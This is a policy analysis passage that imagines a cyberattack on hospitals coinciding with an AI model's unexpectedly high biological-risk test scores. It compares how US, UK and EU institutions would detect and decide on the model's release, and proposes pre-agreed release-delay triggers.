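Suppose criminals begin to exploit a flaw in hospital software on Monday, and by Wednesday hospitals in several countries have switched off their computers. On Thursday an AI company finds that its next model, due for release in two weeks, scores far higher than expected on biological tests. Nobody has misused the model, and nobody knows how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

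| | Who would notice | Who could decide | Who would be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company, and CAISI if it had access | Mainly the company; the government might try export controls again | Biologists at CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories |
| United Kingdom | The company, and AISI if it had access | The company; ministers could ask it to wait | AISI's biological researchers and the defence laboratory's scientists |
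| European Union | The company, then the AI Office when it received the company's report | The company first; the Commission could restrict the model in the EU | Biological specialists at the AI Office, if it had enough of them, and at HERA |

Biologists would mostly be available because they can't repair hospital software. Governments would be short of people needed in both emergencies, such as ministers, lawyers, and the engineers who run AI tests. Health officials would be busy moving patients. At CAISI, which has few staff, the same managers might have to supervise both responses.

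In the United States, the company might keep the score to itself, since the June order covers only cyber skills. Hersman's centre would give the company a safer way to share it, and could check whether any known group was looking for this kind of help. Ortega's reporting rule would not apply because the company had not released the model.

In Europe, the company would have to compare the score with its own risk tiers before release. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could not go ahead without more safeguards. But a high score is not a serious incident under the code, so the incident deadlines would not apply. The AI Office might receive the company's report while its own managers were dealing with the hospitals.

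Independent testers might be able to check the score before the planned release if they already had access and standard tests. They could not run a proper laboratory trial in that time, since the 2025 trial lasted eight weeks. Someone would have to decide on incomplete evidence while senior officials were already overloaded.

A trigger agreed in advance would probably help most at this point. For example, the government and the company could have agreed that a score above a certain level would delay release for 30 days and start an independent review. A mid-level official could then apply it on Thursday afternoon without waiting for a minister. Ministers would need to get involved only if the review found something serious, and by then the hospitals might be working again. In the United States, such an arrangement would need the company's consent or a new law.

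DNA suppliers would still screen orders that week, which is a strength of layered biosecurity. But disease surveillance would be less reliable, because hospitals without computers might be slow to report unusual illnesses. One emergency could therefore weaken the defences against the other even if no money or staff moved between them.

Every government in this position would need a named deputy with the authority and staff to handle the second problem. Britain plans to hold an exercise in 2027. If the organisers simulated a cyberattack, they could deliver the biological test result on the second day and see who dealt with it.
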